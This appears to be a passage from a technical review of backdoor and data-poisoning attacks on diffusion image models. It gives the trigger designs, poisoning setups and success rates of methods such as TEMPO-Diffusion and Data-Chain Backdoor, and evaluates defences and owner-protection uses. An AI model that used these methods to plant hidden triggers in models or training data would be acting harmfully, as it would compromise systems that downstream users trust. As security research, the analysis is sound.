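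Jang and colleagues argue that attacks requiring access to a model's weights are increasingly impractical, because people now fine-tune open models on their own computers. Their attacker instead uploads a poisoned dataset to a sharing site. In their example, a company hides its new logo in good-quality pictures, and users who train on them unknowingly advertise the brand. However, these users usually start from a downloaded model, and BadT2I's patch backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning, so an attacker could still reach them by distributing a backdoored model.

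### The objection to triggers in the starting noise

Aiken and colleagues argue that attackers can't access the starting noise on a victim's machine, so "such attacks have little practical value". In their view, making the trigger invisible or hard to recover doesn't help, and a backdoor is a realistic threat only if it can also activate naturally, at a rate the attacker controls.

The objection is strong for models that generate pictures from noise alone. Many programs let users choose a seed, the number that starts the random number generator, but choosing a seed doesn't let an attacker add a pattern to the noise. BadDiffusion's grey square can shift the average of the values it covers by 12 standard deviations. Trying all $2^{64}$ seeds of a typical generator would have less than a one in a trillion chance of producing such a shift at that spot. An attacker who had broken into the machine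 could add the trigger directly, but could just as easily replace the finished picture.

The objection doesn't apply when the user gives the model a picture that contains the trigger, as in BadDiffusion's tests on damaged photographs. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) uses existing software to add an invisible watermark to a picture as the trigger, and plants the backdoor through poisoned training data alone. An attacker could post such a picture online and wait for someone to edit it. Visible triggers are less practical because the user might notice them before editing the picture. *TrojanEdit* (2024) extends attacks on editing models to triggers in both the picture and the instruction.

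In *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion*, the trigger is in the guiding image, which the user also supplies. This image is often a map, such as the outlines a program extracts from a photograph. An attacker who supplied only the photograph would need a trigger that survived the extraction.

The objection doesn't apply to prompt triggers either. A user might type "beautiful cat" by chance, or copy a prompt from a website without seeing the zero-width space in it. If the model runs as an online service, the attacker can type the trigger, but the picture then goes to the attacker instead of a victim.

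### A backdoor that appears without a trigger

Aiken and colleagues designed TEMPO-Diffusion to meet their own objection. It targets people who download a diffusion model to generate extra training images for a classifier. Some of the generated images contain a patch, and the classifier learns to respond to it. The attacker never needs access to the starting noise.

The researchers adapted Google's CIFAR-10 model to take a class name as an input and chose one class as the victim. Some training examples of that class carry a trigger in the noise, but only during part of the forward process. In the main experiments, the trigger measured 4 by 4 pixels and was present from step 250 to step 750. Above step 750, the model learns to produce an ordinary picture. From step 750 down, it learns to produce a picture with an 8-by-8-pixel magenta square. Examples of other classes also contain the trigger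 but keep their ordinary pictures as targets, so the model learns to ignore the trigger for those classes.

The averaging argument may explain why the square also appears without the trigger. A trigger with only 48 values is hard to distinguish from noise, so the denoiser may sometimes respond to ordinary noise as if it contained the trigger and begin to draw the square. Below step 250, the training examples lead to the square without containing the trigger, so the model would then finish drawing it. In one experiment on German traffic signs, the square appeared without a trigger about 15 per cent of the time in models trained with a 4-pixel trigger and about 1 per cent with an 8-pixel one, which fits this explanation. But in the experiments with a time window, Aiken and colleagues report that larger triggers produced the square more often, even from ordinary noise, so the cause is uncertain.

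#### Results for the generator and the classifier

The researchers tested three versions of the attack. When the user asks for the victim class, the poisoned pictures show that class with the square ("same-class"), one particular other class with the square ("one-to-one"), or any class with the square ("all-to-one"). The user labels all these pictures as the class requested. The researchers then trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the generated pictures and tested them on pictures with the square. They used CIFAR-10, the German signs (GTSRB) and CALISA, a new set of Canadian and American signs.

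| Dataset and version | Square without trigger, DDPM | Square without trigger, DDIM | Success against classifier, DDPM | Success against classifier, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same-class | 8.8% | 10.2% | 96.5% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one | 28.5% | 18.0% | 90.6% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 15.0% | 11.7% | 95.0% | 69.4% |
| GTSRB, same-class | 11.5% | 10.9% | 28.4% | 17.6% |
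| GTSRB, one-to-one | 22.3% | 21.9% | 80.3% | 98.5% |
| GTSRB, all-to-one | 6.2% | 7.8% | 98.5% | 79.0% |
| CALISA, same-class | 11.7% | 13.3% | 64.4% | 28.6% |
| CALISA, one-to-one | 2.7% | 3.9% | 100.0% | 53.8% |
| CALISA, all-to-one | 18.4% | 14.8% | 86.9% | 96.5% |

An attack can succeed with very few bad pictures. In the one-to-one test on CALISA with DDPM, a rate of 2.7 per cent means about 27 pictures with the square among the 40,000 generated, yet the attack on the classifier always succeeded. The same-class version was weakest on the traffic signs, probably because its pictures show the correct sign, which makes the classifier less likely to rely on the square.

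These results only partly meet the researchers' own standard. The researchers say the attacker determines how often the square appears, but the same trigger size and window produced rates from 2.7 to 28.5 per cent. The attacker can measure the rate before publishing the model, but these experiments don't show precise control over it. Aiken and colleagues also concede that the one-to-one version doesn't yet work as intended on classifiers. The square was supposed to change the label of only one class, but it affected others too.

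With DDPM, adding the trigger to the noise raised the rate by less than 6 percentage points in eight of the nine tests. With DDIM, the rate was above 50 per cent in eight of nine. If the researchers put the trigger in the starting noise, the difference probably comes from the samplers. On the standard schedule, DDPM replaces so much of the noise that only about a tenth of the trigger's strength remains at step 750, when the window opens. DDIM adds no fresh noise and keeps nearly all of the trigger's strength.

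#### Would the user notice?

Aiken and colleagues call the effect on image quality negligible. That is true with DDPM, where the FID rose by at most 0.22. With DDIM it rose by about 3 in two of the CIFAR-10 tests, and with another fast sampler by as much as 6.3 on the German signs. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 4.7 percentage points. (The paper's text gives a loss of about 12 per cent on CIFAR-10, which doesn't match its published figures.)

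A user would probably notice the magenta squares in the generated pictures. The researchers chose that colour so that a program could count the squares easily. They expect real attackers to use something subtler, but they don't test whether a subtler patch would work as well.

Aiken and colleagues tested Elijah, the defence that reconstructs triggers, five times on each model. At its usual setting of 0.5, it never recovered a working trigger on CIFAR-10, but it succeeded in 15 of 15 attempts on GTSRB and 12 of 15 on CALISA. At a setting of 1, it succeeded in 6 of 15 attempts on CIFAR-10. They still consider it impractical because the defender has to repeat the search for every class and inspect many pictures, and some recovered triggers have only a weak effect. But the search usually worked on the traffic signs, so the main obstacle there is the amount of work.

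### Passing a backdoor to a classifier

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, study the same route with a simpler method. The attacker stamps a trigger on training pictures of one class, keeps the correct labels and trains a diffusion model with the ordinary loss. The model learns the trigger as part of that class. A user who generates a classifier's training pictures with this model gets correctly labeled pictures that contain the trigger, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with that class. Anyone who can show the classifier a picture with the trigger can then set off the backdoor.

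For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a diffusion model from scratch and mixed its pictures with an equal number of clean, real ones. They used four existing triggers and a variant of their own. The table compares the resulting attack success rates with those of direct poisoning, in which the trigger is in the classifier's real training pictures:

| Trigger | Direct, 5% poisoned | Through generator, all target-class pictures stamped | Direct, 2.5% poisoned | Through generator, half stamped |
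|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (faint stripes) | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| U-COMBAT (their variant) | 97.7% | 79.8% | 93.3% | 65.2% |

Simple triggers such as stripes remained largely effective after passing through the generator, while finely detailed ones lost much of their effect. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was between 94.2 and 94.6 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent for a classifier trained without generated pictures, so a user would see the improvement they had hoped for.

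Pan and colleagues found that generated pictures could clean a poisoned dataset, which seems to contradict this. But their method worked best at a poison rate of 1 per cent, when only about 8 per cent of the training pictures with the target caption contained the trigger. By contrast, the attacker in Lu and colleagues' study controls the generator's training and adds the trigger to at least half of the pictures in the target class.

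#### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion

Few attackers can afford to train a large image model from scratch, so Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, which took about an hour. Ordinary fine-tuning with the COMBAT trigger failed, with a success rate of 2.5 per cent and an FID of 79. Stable Diffusion's compression blurs fine patterns, and denoising tends to smooth away what remains.

The researchers made the trigger more robust to blurring and used the same pattern for every picture. They also changed the loss to keep other classes clean and to separate stamped pictures from unstamped ones. The success rate then rose to 46.5 per cent and the FID fell to 25, close to the 23 of a model fine-tuned on clean pictures. Without the protection for other classes, the success rate was 0.2 per cent. With the stripes as the trigger, it was 63.7 per cent. These figures are somewhat flattering,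 because the researchers tested the fine-tuned version with stronger triggers than they had trained it on, two and a half times as strong for U-COMBAT.

The attack also worked when the user had few real pictures. In one test, a classifier learned each class from five real pictures and 800 generated ones. Accuracy on clean pictures rose by more than ten percentage points, and the backdoor still passed to the classifier. Two defences made for classifiers failed. Neural Cleanse didn't flag the backdoored classifiers, and pruning inactive neurons never removed the backdoor without damaging accuracy.

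### Backdoors that protect the model's owner

A model's owner can use a backdoor as a licence check. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GoodDiffusion*, reverse the usual arrangement, so that the model works properly only when its input carries a signature and otherwise produces a warning picture. They tested this on diffusion bridge models, which start from a picture instead of noise and can sharpen, enlarge or repair it. The owner can therefore add the signature to the picture. The training loss combines the two cases:

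$$L = \pi\,L_{\text{signed}} + (1-\pi)\,L_{\text{unsigned}}$$

The correct answer is the improved picture for signed inputs and the warning for unsigned ones. The researchers set $\pi$ to 0.5, so both cases occur equally often.

In their scenario, a thief copies the model from a customer's server but can't reach the separate service that issues signatures. If every picture has the same signature, the thief can find a substitute by optimisation, much as Elijah searches for triggers. The substitute gave good results for 98.5 per cent of enlarged pictures, 69.2 per cent of repaired ones and almost 100 per cent of sharpened ones.

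Qin and colleagues therefore trained a second network, $g$, that makes a different signature for each picture $x$ and blends it in:

$$\tilde x = 0.9\,x + 0.1\,g(x)$$

The same kind of search then produced good results for at most 0.04 per cent of pictures. It still partly defeated the protection, because the thief's outputs were closer to the desired pictures than the warning was. The thief in this test looked for a single pattern that would work on every picture. A thief who had collected many signed pictures might instead train a network to imitate the signatures.

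Paying customers also lose some image quality. When the models enlarged portraits, the FID rose from 12.7 to 16.2 in one and from 13.4 to 28.6 in another, though Qin and colleagues describe the drop in quality as slight. Customers also have to request a signature for every picture.

A backdoor can also serve as an ownership mark. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes that owners plant a backdoor with an invisible trigger in a model that follows text instructions, then try the trigger on a suspected copy. If the copy produces the target picture whatever the instruction, it probably derives from their model. An earlier kind of mark used a word in the prompt as its trigger, whereas the paper describes the invisible trigger as robust to different edits and instructions.

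### Evidence of real attacks

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case of a backdoored diffusion model being used against a victim outside research. The closest evidence is of malicious code in model files. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by JFrog, another security company, that found such code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or less than 0.04 per cent. So people do upload harmful models to the sites these attack scenarios depend on.

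Malicious code in a model file is different from a learned backdoor, which is stored in the model's weights. Trend Micro warns that code scanners and lists of software components are poorly suited to finding learned backdoors, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. But attackers may also have little reason to use learned backdoors, because malicious code can give them control of the victim's computer, while most of the backdoors described here only change a picture.
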